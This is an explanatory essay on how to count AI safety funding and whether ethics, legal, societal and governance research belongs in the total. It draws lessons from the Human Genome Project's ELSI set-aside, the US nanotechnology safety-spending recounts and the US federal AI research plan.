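# Does research on the ethics, law and social effects of AI count as AI safety funding?

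## What is being counted, and why the answer changes the total

AI safety funding is the money that governments, foundations and companies spend on preventing harm from artificial intelligence. People add it up to see whether the field is growing and to compare it with the much larger sums spent on making AI more powerful. A safety total is a published sum of this funding for one funder, a country or the whole world.

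*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists some early funding estimates: about $9 million for 2017, from the Center for Effective Altruism; about $40 million for 2019, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours; and between $10 million and $50 million for 2020, from the philosopher Toby Ord. These estimates cover slightly different things, so they don't form a single series. The 2017 figure covers all AI safety spending. The 2019 figure covers only money from effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who try to do the most good per dollar. Ord's figure covers money that went to reducing risk from AI.

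Public money is harder to classify. Governments often fund AI research under the heading of trustworthy AI, an official umbrella term for AI that is reliable, safe, fair, private, explainable and accountable. Because the term covers so much, a single award may well pay for engineers, lawyers and sociologists together, and a research centre with such an award is a bundled institute. A computer scientist there might test whether a chatbot will give instructions for making a weapon, while a sociologist interviews nurses about how a diagnostic tool has changed their work. The grant database lists a single amount for both projects, so anyone adding up AI safety funding has to count all of it, some of it or none.

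### The kinds of research inside one award

Technical AI safety research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and testing whether they do. A typical project is a red-teaming study, in which researchers attack a language model with deceptive prompts, record which harmful requests it fulfils, and retrain it on the failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out priorities for this field. They range from assessing risk, to designing reliable systems and controlling them after release, to preparing society for failures and misuse.

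They exclude AI policy research and describe the technical work as "making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". "Trustworthy" here mostly means engineering, but in the name of a government institute it can also cover the sociologist's interviews, so an award's title is little help in classifying the research. Even this technical agenda includes some social research, such as real-world trials of how chatbots affect users' mental health.

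AI governance research studies the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that could steer how people build and use AI. A typical project drafts a licensing scheme that requires developers to get a permit before training a model above a certain size. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts the field by purpose. Some work clarifies the problem, for instance by estimating when advanced systems will arrive and who is likely to build them. Other work identifies which governments, companies or standards bodies could influence AI, and by what means. The rest proposes measures such as licensing, safety practices inside AI laboratories, international agreements or a pause in development.

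ELSI research studies the ethical, legal and societal implications of a technology. The label comes from the Human Genome Project, and some European programmes use ELSA instead, where the A stands for "aspects". A typical project on AI would interview job applicants rejected by a hiring algorithm to find out whether they knew an algorithm was involved and whether they could contest the result. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, give several reasons for doing such work, including limiting harm and misuse, helping the public to discuss a new science, and spreading its benefits evenly. The range of reasons matters for the count because a study of who benefits from a technology may not address harm at all.

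### Where ELSI and governance research overlap

Legal scholars are the hardest researchers to classify. Suppose one studies who should pay when an AI system injures someone. The project looks like ELSI research if its subject is patients and a faulty diagnostic tool, but like governance research if its subject is whether strict liability (a duty to pay for damage even without fault) would make developers more careful before they release a powerful model. Both versions would draw on largely the same statutes and court cases, and the same scholar could quite possibly do both.

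Research on audits, in which outsiders check a system or a company against some standard, is similarly split between ethics and safety. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract, with one list of topics for ethics and another for safety. Auditing and policy appear on both lists. They found 178 ethics papers on auditing and 183 on governance and law, compared with 13 safety papers on auditing and outside evaluation and 28 on technical governance and policy. Counting only the safety papers would leave out more than nine in ten of the auditing papers. The study doesn't cover law journals and think-tank reports, where much governance research appears, so the proportions may differ there.

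The two fields also overlap on public oversight. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the US agency with the longest-running ELSI programme, lists law, regulation and policy among its ELSI topics, including how different countries regulate and oversee new genomic technologies. The same topic applied to AI would fit comfortably in a governance research agenda. Some people who work on extreme risks see the two groups as colleagues. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), in its *RFI Response* (2022) to the White House, wrote that experts in moral philosophy, law and social science need some knowledge of how AI works to contribute to AI governance.

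The clearer difference is that ELSI work usually starts from what a technology is doing to people now, while the governance research that safety donors fund usually starts from the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. These are risks of very large-scale harm, such as mass death or lasting loss of human control over AI.

A similar split runs through AI research more widely, between people who work on "ethics" and people who work on "safety". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers with whom among 4,564 authors and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The abstracts differ as well. In Silva and Oduro's count, 78% of ethics papers mentioned some harm that AI does to people or social groups, against 11% of safety papers. (A general mention of catastrophic risk did not qualify, which lowers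 the safety figure somewhat.)

Researchers' starting points are still a poor test for sorting awards. *Advanced AI Governance* covers research on today's systems by people with no particular interest in advanced AI, as long as it offers lessons for governing advanced AI. It also covers case studies of other technologies. By that standard, a good share of ELSI research is already governance research, whatever the researchers intended when they applied for funding.

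### Three counting rules and one formula

Whole-award counting includes the full value of an award in the safety total if any of the award's main aims is safety. Its advantage is that a compiler needs only the award's public description. Exclusion leaves out all ethics, legal, social and governance work, so the total covers only engineering. Apportionment counts only the share of an award that pays for qualifying work. This is more exact, but it requires a budget breakdown, and someone has to decide what qualifies.

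All three fit one formula:

safety total = sum over all awards of (amount × qualifying share)

Each rule is a different way of setting the qualifying share, a number between 0 and 1. A hypothetical institute receives $10 million and spends 40% of it on technical safety, 30% on governance research, and 30% on ethics and public engagement. Safety is one of its main aims.

| Rule | Qualifying share | Enters the safety total |
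|---|---|---|
| Whole-award counting | 1.0 | $10 million |
| Exclusion | 0.4 | $4 million |
| Apportionment, governance qualifies | 0.7 | $7 million |
| Apportionment, governance does not qualify | 0.4 | $4 million |

The highest figure is two and a half times the lowest, even though the institute's work is the same in each case. If a country's public AI safety money goes mainly to bundled institutes, its national total will vary by roughly the same factor.

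Whole-award counting includes either all of an award or none of it. If the institute spent only $1 million of its $10 million on technical safety, the full $10 million would still count if the compiler judged safety to be one of its main aims, but nothing would count if the compiler judged safety to be a side interest. The amount counted therefore depends heavily on how the applicants worded their summary.

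Exclusion and apportionment without governance both give a total of $4 million here, but they are different rules. Exclusion disqualifies every ethics or governance project in advance. A compiler who uses apportionment leaves open whether any of them qualify, and has to define "safety" before calculating the total.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three meanings of the term, and each gives the invented institute a different figure. Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which finds and reduces hazards in engineered systems. This excludes proposals for licensing AI models and leaves $4 million. Under the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is about catastrophic risks from future systems. Governance research on advanced AI counts, but technical work on the everyday faults of current products may not, so the figure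 could be above or below $4 million.

The two philosophers favour the Safety Conception, under which any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, whether the harm is a biased hiring tool or a pandemic. This includes the governance work and much of the ethics work. They exclude research on who holds power legitimately, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on new forms of political representation, because its main purpose is not to reduce harm. The invented institute's total would be between $7 million and $10 million, and a compiler would have to read the project descriptions to narrow that range.

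Evidence from published papers suggests that the $4 million for technical work is more open to dispute than the rest of the count. Silva and Oduro compared their classification with Roytburg and Miller's on papers that both had examined. They agreed with 81% of the 2,091 ethics labels but only 27% of the 1,882 safety labels. Roytburg and Miller had used a broad definition of safety that includes robustness, meaning steady performance on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, and methods for estimating the uncertainty of a model's answers. Silva and Oduro counted only work on highly capable systems as safety and moved most of the rest to "reliability" or to general machine learning.

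If the institute's technical budget shrank in the same proportion as the paper count, its $4 million would become about $1.1 million, though spending may not track the number of papers. A compiler who closely examines whether the sociologists' work counts but includes all the engineers' work without question may be focusing on the smaller uncertainty.

### Comparing a total with spending on capabilities

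People usually compare AI safety totals with spending on AI capabilities, the money that goes into making AI systems able to do more. Casper and colleagues, for example, write that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, and call for more public and private money for safety research. Such a comparison is implicitly a ratio, and social research can be counted in either the safety figure or the capabilities figure.

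Suppose the government that funds the invented institute also runs a $100 million programme to build better AI models, and $20 million of it pays for legal advice, ethics reviews and studies of users. A compiler could reasonably count both awards in full and report that the country spends $1 on safety for every $10 on capabilities. The compiler could also reasonably exclude social and governance research from both awards, which leaves $4 million for safety and $80 million for capabilities, or $1 for every $20.

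The ratio of safety to capabilities funding becomes misleading when the two sides are counted by different rules. It is 1 to 25 if only the safety count is narrowed, and 1 to 8 if only the capabilities count is. An advocate for more safety funding could cite the first ratio and a minister defending the budget could cite the second, both with correct arithmetic.

If ethics and legal research counts as safety when a safety institute does it, the same sort of research should count when it happens inside the capabilities programme. The $20 million then moves from capabilities to safety, and the comparison becomes $30 million for safety against $80 million for capabilities. Most of that $30 million would come from a programme that was not set up for safety.

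An official comparison shows how much the total can depend on what is counted. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) list new funding for resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm by AI, and judge it small relative to overall AI investment. Their list includes social spending: $50 million from OpenAI for purposes such as AI literacy and economic opportunity, and $10 million from Anthropic for research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact. It also includes a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation to causes that include technical solutions for resilience.

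For overall investment, they cite $33.9 billion of private money for generative AI in 2024 and $500 billion over four years for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Counted whole, the pledge is almost three quarters of the $33.9 billion, though it may take years to pay out. It is 5% of the Stargate figure, and less if only part of it goes to resilience. The $33.9 billion is a whole-award figure, because investors in an AI company pay for its lawyers and policy staff along with its engineers.

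## The Human Genome Project: where the ELSI category began

The Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, was the first major US science programme to reserve part of its budget for studying its own effects on society. The American side was run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and the Department of Energy (DOE), which had long studied how radiation affects human health. In autumn 1988 NIH chose James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, to lead its genome office. At the press conference on his appointment, Watson said NIH should "devote real money" to the social problems that genetic knowledge would bring. Dolan and colleagues date the press conference to October, but Hanna (1995), in *Society's Choices*, lists an NIH videotape of it from 26 September.

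The worry arose partly because eugenicists had used ideas about heredity to justify forced sterilisation in the United States, and the Nazis had used them to justify genocide. Geneticists also expected tests for many diseases to arrive years before treatments. In the meantime, a person could lose a job or insurance over an illness that doctors could not yet cure.

DOE was slower to commit money. At a 1989 hearing, Al Gore, then a senator, learned that the department had no ELSI budget. He told an official that setting one aside would signal whether it deserved to be taken seriously. Watson warned the department that Congress would otherwise "chop your head off". DOE agreed, and both agencies had ELSI programmes by 1990.

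### From 3% to 5%

The project's first five-year plan, NIH and DOE's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), put ELSI's share of the genome budget at about 3%. NIH's ELSI funding for fiscal 1990 was $1,571,036, according to NHGRI (2024), the institute that grew out of Watson's office. That was about 2.6% of the $59.5 million NIH then expected to spend on the genome. NIH raised its share to 5% in 1991, while DOE stayed at 3%.

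Congress turned NIH's practice into law in June 1993 with *Public Law 103-43*, which requires the director of the NIH genome centre to make "not less than 5 percent" of its money available for ethical and legal issues, including patents. The director may make less available if too few ethics proposals pass review, but has to certify this to a House and a Senate committee. The requirement doesn't apply to DOE.

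In practice, ELSI spending has stayed close to the minimum. Watson suggested in 1991 that it could reach 10% by 1996, but Dolan and colleagues put it at between 5.1% and 5.4% in every year from 2018 to 2021. Those are shares of NHGRI's budget for outside researchers, so ELSI's share of the institute's total spending is smaller.

The sums still grew because the genome budget did. By the end of fiscal 1999, NIH had spent more than $58 million on ELSI and DOE about $18.2 million, over $76 million in total. These figures come from ERPEG's *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000), an evaluation by a group of outside experts set up by the two agencies' advisory councils. In fiscal 2023 NHGRI's set-aside was $23.5 million, about fifteen times the 1990 figure before adjusting for inflation. A few per cent of a large science budget was a lot of money for ethicists. *Adapt or perish?*,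 a history of such programmes, describes NIH as suddenly the largest public funder of bioethics research in the world.

### How the set-aside works

A set-aside is a fixed share of a science budget that a funder reserves for one purpose, in this case research grants. The genome centre publishes a call for proposals, and scholars at universities and institutes apply. In the programme's early years, a panel of bioethicists, lawyers, philosophers, geneticists and other specialists judged each proposal, and the centre's advisory council then reviewed it. Because the money is reserved, ethicists don't have to compete with sequencing laboratories for it, but they must apply to the body whose science they study.

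Spending is much easier to add up for a set-aside than for a bundled institute, because the ELSI share is public from the start. Someone separating ELSI from the rest of NIH's genome grants could assume a 5% share and be nearly right. The total would be slightly low, because NIH and DOE used their administrative budgets to pay for the ELSI working group, a committee of outside experts that advised both programmes until 1997.

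### What the money paid for

By 2000 NIH had supported more than 190 ELSI projects and DOE more than 95. ERPEG sorted them into four areas: privacy and the fair use of genetic information, the use of genetic tests in medicine, the ethics of genetic research, and education.

The cystic fibrosis studies are an example of the work on testing. Carriers of the disease are healthy but can pass it on to their children, and by 1990 doctors had a test that could identify most carriers. Before screening became routine, the working group wanted evidence on how people would react to it. In 1991 NIH invited proposals, and eight research institutions received a total of $1 million to find out which clinical practices helped people understand their results and best protected them from psychological harm, stigma and discrimination.

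Work on privacy included a draft Genetic Privacy Act, which DOE funded. On research ethics, a workshop considered the ethical and legal status of tissue samples that laboratories had stored, including what consent researchers needed to use them. The education money went to school materials, television series and CD-ROMs. Training has since become a substantial cost too, at about $4 million in fiscal 2020, or 18% of NHGRI's ELSI budget.

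### Who controlled the research

In 1996, a dispute over the working group's independence led its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, to resign. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson at the NIH genome centre, had vetoed a plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, and Andrews accused the centre of interfering with the group's budget and position statements. Troy Duster, the sociologist who took over temporarily, wanted the group to be autonomous and asked why the genome budget shouldn't be split equally between the science and its social consequences.

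Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy needed some limits because it was not a free-standing commission. Collins and a DOE official then commissioned an outside review. The reviewers found the group's mandate too broad for any single body and recommended a new policy committee under the health secretary. The group's remaining members resigned.

Dolan and colleagues suggest that Collins may have wanted to get rid of a group that set its own agenda, or that the review may simply have moved the group's policy work to other committees. They add that few of those committees were truly independent of NIH.

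The grants are easier to defend because any US scholar can compete for one and the researchers stay close to the science as it develops. But peer review probably protects individual studies better than it protects the overall agenda. ERPEG found too few studies of how genetics affects families and communities, and Dolan and colleagues suspect that NHGRI gives lower priority to work with no eventual use in medicine.

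### Influence on policy

Hanna, a science policy consultant, argued that the programme had no clear way to influence policy. Grant holders wrote for academic journals, and nobody was responsible for turning their findings into recommendations. A committee of the House of Representatives reached a similar conclusion in 1992. Timing was also a problem. The cystic fibrosis researchers started work in 1992, the same year Congress's technology assessment office published a report on carrier screening, and by early 1993 much of the debate had died down.

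Hanna nevertheless credited those studies with changing clinical research. They examined the psychological and social effects of a test when such trials dealt mainly with safety, reliability and efficacy, and the National Cancer Institute later did the same. ERPEG was more positive about the effect on policy, finding that the draft Genetic Privacy Act had directly affected state legislation. Dolan and colleagues think it would be a mistake to require every ELSI programme to show a direct effect on policy, but they want funders to state clearly who is responsible for putting the research to use.

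The best-known test of the programme's influence is the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars US health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. Dolan and colleagues list it among the concrete outcomes of ELSI research. The programme took up the issue early. In 1991 the working group formed a task force on insurance, which included insurers and patients' groups and reported in 1993. Also in 1991, the group asked the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law to cover genetic discrimination in its new disability rules, but the agency adopted none of the group's recommendations.

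Other bodies, including Congress's technology assessment office and the insurance industry's trade associations, were studying the same questions, and Congress passed the act fifteen years after the task force's report, so it is hard to say how much credit ELSI research deserves. NHGRI writes that scholarship on privacy and discrimination "contributed momentum" to legislation, which seems a fair description.

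### Did the programme legitimise the science?

Some critics thought ELSI's real purpose was to protect the genome project. Andrews reported hearing Watson say that the ideal group would "talk and talk and never get anything done". *Grand Challenges in Global Health*, a paper on a later ethics programme, quotes Watson on ELSI: "It kept us from being attacked." Some scholars add that researchers who depend on the genome budget have little choice but to help make the science acceptable to the public.

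People who had worked closely with Watson on the programme told Hanna that the commitment was sincere. Watson also insisted that the working group include Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist sceptical of the genome project. Both accounts may well be true, because a study of how insurers use genetic tests can be useful even if it also gives the project political cover.

Other commentators worry instead that ELSI scholars exaggerate speculative harms and turn the public against promising research. Some genome scientists thought the money should have gone to science.

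### A category apart from safety

In their 1990 plan, NIH and DOE listed ethics as one of seven goal areas, alongside mapping, data and training, and did not classify ELSI research as safety research. The plan's rough budget puts ethics under infrastructure, with public databases, conferences and administration, and has no line for safety.

An older NIH body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, was responsible for laboratory safety. It grew out of the 1970s debate about the dangers of combining DNA from different organisms, and it reviewed such experiments. Hanna points out that its original job did not include monitoring how people would use the resulting genetic information. The work of the two groups overlapped a little, since the committee began to consider the social implications of gene therapy in 1983 and the ELSI working group's early priorities included the safety of new genetic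 tests.

The aims of ELSI research were closer to safety than its place in the budget suggests. NIH and DOE wanted researchers to anticipate problems and suggest ways to prevent them. Research on preventing genetic discrimination would count as safety work if Harding and Kirk-Giannini's harm-reduction standard were applied to genetics instead of AI. The working group also proposed research on free will and the concept of disease, which probably would not meet that standard.

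*From reading to writing genomes* describes ELSI as a template for funders in the US and abroad, and the European Union based its 1994 ELSA label partly on it. In 2001, the Dutch government reserved 4% of a €189 million genomics budget for similar work. These programmes adopted a category designed around the implications of a technology, with safety handled elsewhere.

The distinction between ELSI research and safety research mattered little for genome sequencing, since reading DNA itself poses few physical dangers. It matters more for technologies that can also injure people directly. The US nanotechnology programme came to report safety research and societal research on separate lines, and the federal AI research plan has separate headings for them. Anyone who uses these labels to add up safety funding will exclude ELSI research by default, even though the category comes from a project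 that had no safety budget to include it in.

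## The US nanotechnology programme: when auditors recounted safety research

The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates US government research on materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre. Familiar substances can behave differently at that size, which makes them useful but their dangers harder to predict. Agencies report research on those dangers as environmental, health and safety (EHS) research. In 2008, Congress's auditors and a Washington research group each checked how much EHS research the government actually funded. Both found less than the official total, but their figures differed widely.

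The initiative has no research budget of its own. In fiscal 2006, 13 agencies spent about $1.3 billion of their own money on nanotechnology and reported how much went to each subject. These figures make up a budget crosscut, a government table that adds up spending on one subject across many agencies. A crosscut's totals depend on how each agency labels the work it has chosen to fund, unlike the genome project's set-aside, which reserved ELSI money in advance.

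### How safety and societal research became separate categories

Congress put ethical, legal and environmental concerns into a single clause of the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). These include the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". The clause requires a research programme to identify such concerns and requires the programme's interdisciplinary research centres to include work on them, which in effect makes each centre a bundled institute. Another section provides for a centre to study nanotechnology's societal implications. The act sets no minimum share of funding for any of this work, but the annual report to Congress must show what the clause's activities cost.

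From fiscal 2005, agencies sorted their nanotechnology research into seven categories. One of them, "societal dimensions", combined environmental, health and safety (EHS) research with education and research on ethical, legal and other societal issues. Because concern about the risks was growing, the agencies agreed to report the two parts separately from the same year, and a new strategic plan made them separate categories in December 2007. *Nanotechnology* (2008), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists $37.7 million for EHS research in fiscal 2006 and $35.7 million for education and societal research.

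Counting all "societal dimensions" funding as safety spending would have given a total of $73.4 million, almost twice the EHS figure. The non-EHS part covered ELSI research but also activities such as producing school materials, technical training and public outreach.

### The first recount: grading projects by relevance

The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars and the Pew Charitable Trusts launched in 2005, doubted the official estimate of nearly $40 million a year. In 2006 its chief science adviser, Andrew Maynard, put spending on highly relevant risk research at as little as $11 million a year, according to the news column *Nano World* (2006).

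In February 2008, the initiative made checking easier by publishing a list of 246 projects from fiscal 2006 in its *Strategy for Nanotechnology-Related Environmental, Health, and Safety Research*. Denison (2008), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, welcomed the detail but thought the document still lacked key elements of a strategy.

The initiative put the cost of these projects at $68 million, compared with $37.7 million in its budget table. It explained that the longer list included work whose main aim was something other than safety. Most of this work was research on measurement techniques or toxicity tests within medical research.

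Maynard's group read the published abstracts and sorted the projects into four grades. Research was "highly relevant" if it focused specifically and explicitly on health, environmental or safety implications, for example by studying a nanomaterial's toxicity. A larger programme got the same grade if most of its work met that test. "Substantially relevant" projects pursued applications or basic science but had a substantial and explicit bearing on risk. The two lowest grades were "some" and "marginal" relevance. The official list left out the projects' individual budgets, so the group estimated them from public sources.

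Maynard (2008) presented the results to a House committee that April, in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*. Only 62 of the 246 projects were highly relevant, and their funding totalled about $12.8 million. Adding the substantially relevant projects raised the total to $28.9 million. These are rough estimates, because the group's published list gives no budget for 16 of the projects it graded highly relevant.

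The grades matter most for large facilities. The government's list included the National High Magnetic Field Laboratory, which had an estimated budget of $28.6 million a year and which Maynard's group graded marginal. Its full budget would have added more than twice as much to the total as all the highly relevant projects together. The official $68 million probably included only a small part of that budget, but readers of the list could not tell how much.

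Maynard called the $68 million figure "highly misleading". That seems a little harsh, because the initiative had explained its wider scope. But it had also presented the list as evidence that the government was supporting more EHS research than people had realised.

The Project's press release, *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research*, instead compared the $13 million with the official $37.7 million, which is fairer. Its claim about Europe's lead is weaker. Maynard's group put European spending on highly relevant research at $23.6 million, but its own inventory of US projects, which included some that the government's list had missed, came to $20.4 million. By those figures, Europe spent about 16% more than the US.

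### The second recount: checking the primary purpose

A Senate committee and the Congressional Nanotechnology Caucus had asked GAO to investigate. In their letter, they complained of a "lack of transparency" about how much money and attention the risks were getting, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell reported in *Senate Requests GAO Review of NNI*.

The auditors collected details of the 119 projects that five agencies had reported as EHS research for fiscal 2006. These agencies accounted for 96% of the reported EHS money. GAO applied the government's own rule, under which a project counts if its primary purpose is to understand and address nanotechnology's risks to health and the environment. Team members independently reviewed abstracts and grant applications. They then discussed doubtful cases with agency officials and changed their decision if the officials could support the original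 label.

The auditors accepted 97 projects worth $30.5 million and rejected 22 worth $6.5 million, about 18% of the total money. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across the sciences, had 20 of the rejected projects, and these made up 30% of its spending on environmental, health and safety (EHS) research. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) had the other two.

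Many of the rejected projects used nanotechnology to deal with some other hazard. Researchers were developing better water filters, treatments for polluted soil, and sensors for toxic gases in workplaces. These projects might well make people safer, but they would not show whether nanomaterials themselves are harmful.

The mistake arose from a change of categories in 2005. Until fiscal 2004, agencies had a category for using nanotechnology to improve the environment. The new categories left it out while many of its projects were still running, so NSF and NIOSH moved them to EHS as the closest match. They probably had a lot of this work to move, because *Environmental risks of nanotechnology* (Dunphy Guzman, 2006) found that federal environmental research on nanotechnology between 2000 and 2004 leaned towards beneficial applications.

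Agencies also had no instructions for dividing one project among several categories. Of the five, only NSF did so. It funded 16 large nanotechnology centres, many of which did some research on risks, and it assigned part of their budgets to EHS.

The official total also left out some useful research. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had used its operating funds for 15 studies of health risks, including one on whether titanium dioxide particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. NIH's work on drug delivery produced data on toxicity, but NIH reported that work elsewhere because its primary purpose was medical. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also reported much of its research on measuring nanomaterials elsewhere, and complained that GAO had not made clear how large this work was. The $30.5 million is therefore a corrected count under one rule, and the government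 spent more than that on research that produced knowledge about risk.

John Marburger, director of the White House science office, generally agreed with the findings but replied that the budget table was "open to reasonable, different interpretations". He argued that agencies already had extensive guidance and that small differences in reporting did not harm research coordination. That may be true, since the auditors found the coordination generally effective. But Congress also needed the figure to judge whether the government was spending enough on risk, and an error of 18% matters more for that purpose.

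### Why the counts differ

All the figures below are for US government spending in 2006.

| Count | What it includes | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Government strategy | 246 projects, including some with another main purpose | $68 million |
| Government budget table | Projects that agencies labelled as primarily about risk | $37.7 million |
| GAO | 97 projects that auditors accepted as primarily about risk | $30.5 million |
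| Maynard, government's list | Highly or substantially relevant | $28.9 million |
| Maynard, government's list | Highly relevant only | $12.8 million |
| Maynard, own inventory | Highly or substantially relevant | $37.8 million |
| Maynard, own inventory | Highly relevant only | $20.4 million |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest, and some of the close matches are coincidences. The $30.5 million and $28.9 million figures, for example, are close even though the second includes NIH drug-delivery projects of a kind that the government had excluded from its EHS budget.

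Most of the gap between the auditors' figure and the $12.8 million comes from NSF. GAO accepted $14.7 million of NSF's spending as primarily about risk, but the budgets of the NSF projects that Maynard's group graded highly relevant totalled only about $1.6 million. The auditors got their projects directly from the agencies, so part of this difference may come from projects missing from the government's published list.

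NSF's large centres may explain some of the rest. NSF could report the share of a centre's budget that went to risk research, but under Maynard's definitions a centre with a significant but minority interest in risk was only "substantially relevant", so the $12.8 million included none of its money.

### No new guidance, and the same error four years later

GAO recommended that the White House science office give agencies better guidance on what to report as EHS research. The office never issued any, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as "Not Implemented".

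In GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012), auditors repeated the check on 236 projects from seven agencies for fiscal 2010. They could not tell whether the primary purpose of 43 projects (18%) was to study risk. Those 43 projects cost $15.5 million out of $91.4 million.

The auditors also found that agencies used different rules for the same category. NSF officials said they reported any project with some relevance to EHS, although the definition required research "primarily directed" at it. NIOSH reported all of its nanotechnology research as EHS because the category matched its mission, even though that mission includes using nanotechnology to solve other safety problems. FDA gave a similar reason for reporting all its nanotechnology research, but part of its job is to judge whether drugs work. NIH had to assign each project wholly to one category, while NIST and NSF could split a project between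 categories.

None of this was necessarily dishonest. Programme managers know their projects best, and Marburger defended relying on their judgement. But nobody routinely checked that they were applying the same rule, because the White House budget office looked only at each agency's total for each category. A draft House bill in 2008 could have increased the pressure to classify generously. It would have required at least 10% of the nanotechnology research budget, about $150 million a year, to go to EHS, and an agency could have moved towards that target by relabelling projects.

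Reported EHS spending rose from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010. The doubtful share was about the same in both checks, so misclassification probably did little to distort the growth. Some of the increase came from changes in which agencies reported. FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission first appeared in the table in 2009 and accounted for $7.8 million of the 2010 total, but FDA had funded nanomaterial studies since at least fiscal 2004.

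### What carries over to AI

The confusion between applications and risks could easily recur with AI. A system that detects malware or predicts floods may make people safer, but building it is not research on the dangers of AI. A search of a grant database for "AI" and "safety" would probably return many such projects, and counting them would inflate the total, as NSF's water filters did.

Outsiders could find these errors only because they could examine individual projects. The federal AI research plan has no dollar figures, so nobody could do a similar recount from the plan alone.

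Maynard's group classified larger programmes by what most of their money paid for. When an institute combines several kinds of research, this rule can make the whole award depend on how one part is classified. The invented $10 million institute used earlier to compare the counting rules spends 40% of its budget on technical safety and 30% on governance research. If only technical safety qualifies, none of the award counts. Including the $3 million of governance research raises the safety share to 70%, which adds the full $10 million to the total.

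Nanotechnology research was easier to classify than AI research in one important respect. Researchers on nanotechnology's risks agreed that their subject was how toxic a material is and how much of it reaches people or the environment. Societal research had no single subject, and Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, mention expected effects on privacy, the workforce, security, health and human cognition. Agencies could therefore fairly easily report the ethicists' work separately from the toxicologists', and the recounts were mostly about engineering and basic science.

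The harm an AI model does depends partly on its abilities, but also on who can use it, what tests its developer runs before release, and what the law requires, so AI has no close equivalent of a toxic dose. Governance research studies access, testing and legal requirements, which makes it harder to separate from safety research than the study of nanotechnology's effects on jobs was from toxicology.

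The stricter of the two recounts, by Maynard's group, treated some governance research as safety research, provided that it dealt directly with how to oversee the technology. The government had listed two NSF grants on regulation and oversight among its risk management projects, and the group graded both highly relevant. Together the grants received about $655,000 a year, roughly 40% of the NSF funding in that grade.

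## The US federal AI research plan: separate headings for implications and safety

The US government's national plan for AI research sets priorities for the many agencies that fund this research. Every version since 2016 has put the ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) of AI under Strategy 3 and the safety and security of AI systems under Strategy 4. These headings can't be used to calculate a safety total that excludes ELSI research, because the federal budget has no figure for either strategy and agencies have listed a lot of safety work under other headings.

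### Three versions of the two strategies

The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD), which coordinates federal research on computing, published the first version, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, in October 2016. Under Strategy 3, the plan called for researchers to study the implications of AI and to design systems that "align with ethical, legal, and societal goals". Under Strategy 4, it called for assurance, before AI systems came into widespread use, that they would operate "in a controlled, well-defined, and well-understood manner".

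Strategy 3 therefore included engineering from the start. A sociologist could study the implications, but designing a system to respect them takes a computer scientist. The short definition in the US government's *National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) covers only the engineering, calling for AI systems that "incorporate ethical, legal, and societal concerns through technical mechanisms". Strategy 4 hardly changed, and the chapters kept the 2016 text, so the social research stayed in the plan.

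The current version is the Executive Office of the President's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). Most of the more than 60 responses to a 2022 request for public comments mentioned Strategy 3 or Strategy 4. In the update, the aim of Strategy 3 is to "understand and mitigate the ethical, legal, and social risks posed by AI". It covers explainability (helping people understand why a system produced a result), privacy-preserving design, and measuring fairness and bias. The aim of Strategy 4 is to design systems that are "trustworthy, reliable, dependable, and safe", which includes testing them and protecting them from attack.

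### Research that fits under both headings

The headings fit the research loosely, as explainability shows. In the 2019 overview, the government put explainability under Strategy 4 (safety), though it also linked the subject to four other strategies. In 2023, the short definition of Strategy 3 (ELSI) mentions explainability and that of Strategy 4 doesn't. If a computer scientist traced which parts of a medical scan led a model to diagnose cancer, someone who followed the headings literally could count the project as safety research in 2019 and ELSI research in 2023.

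The 2023 plan covers bias under both strategies. The Executive Office of the President calls for tools to identify and reduce it under Strategy 3, and lists it among the safety and security concerns about large models under Strategy 4. The plan also defines safety broadly, as "mitigating against a system producing new harm". An AI hiring tool that discriminates against women produces new harm, so much of the fairness research under Strategy 3 would meet the definition of safety under Strategy 4.

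Governance research mostly falls under Strategy 3. The plan leaves regulation to other federal documents, but it describes an immediate need for research on governance structures that can reduce the risks of AI. It suggests a review board that would steer researchers away from questions that risk causing harm without clear benefits. It also suggests borrowing from the regulation of medicines, where companies must run trials and monitor a product after release. Many philanthropic safety funders would probably count such research as safety.

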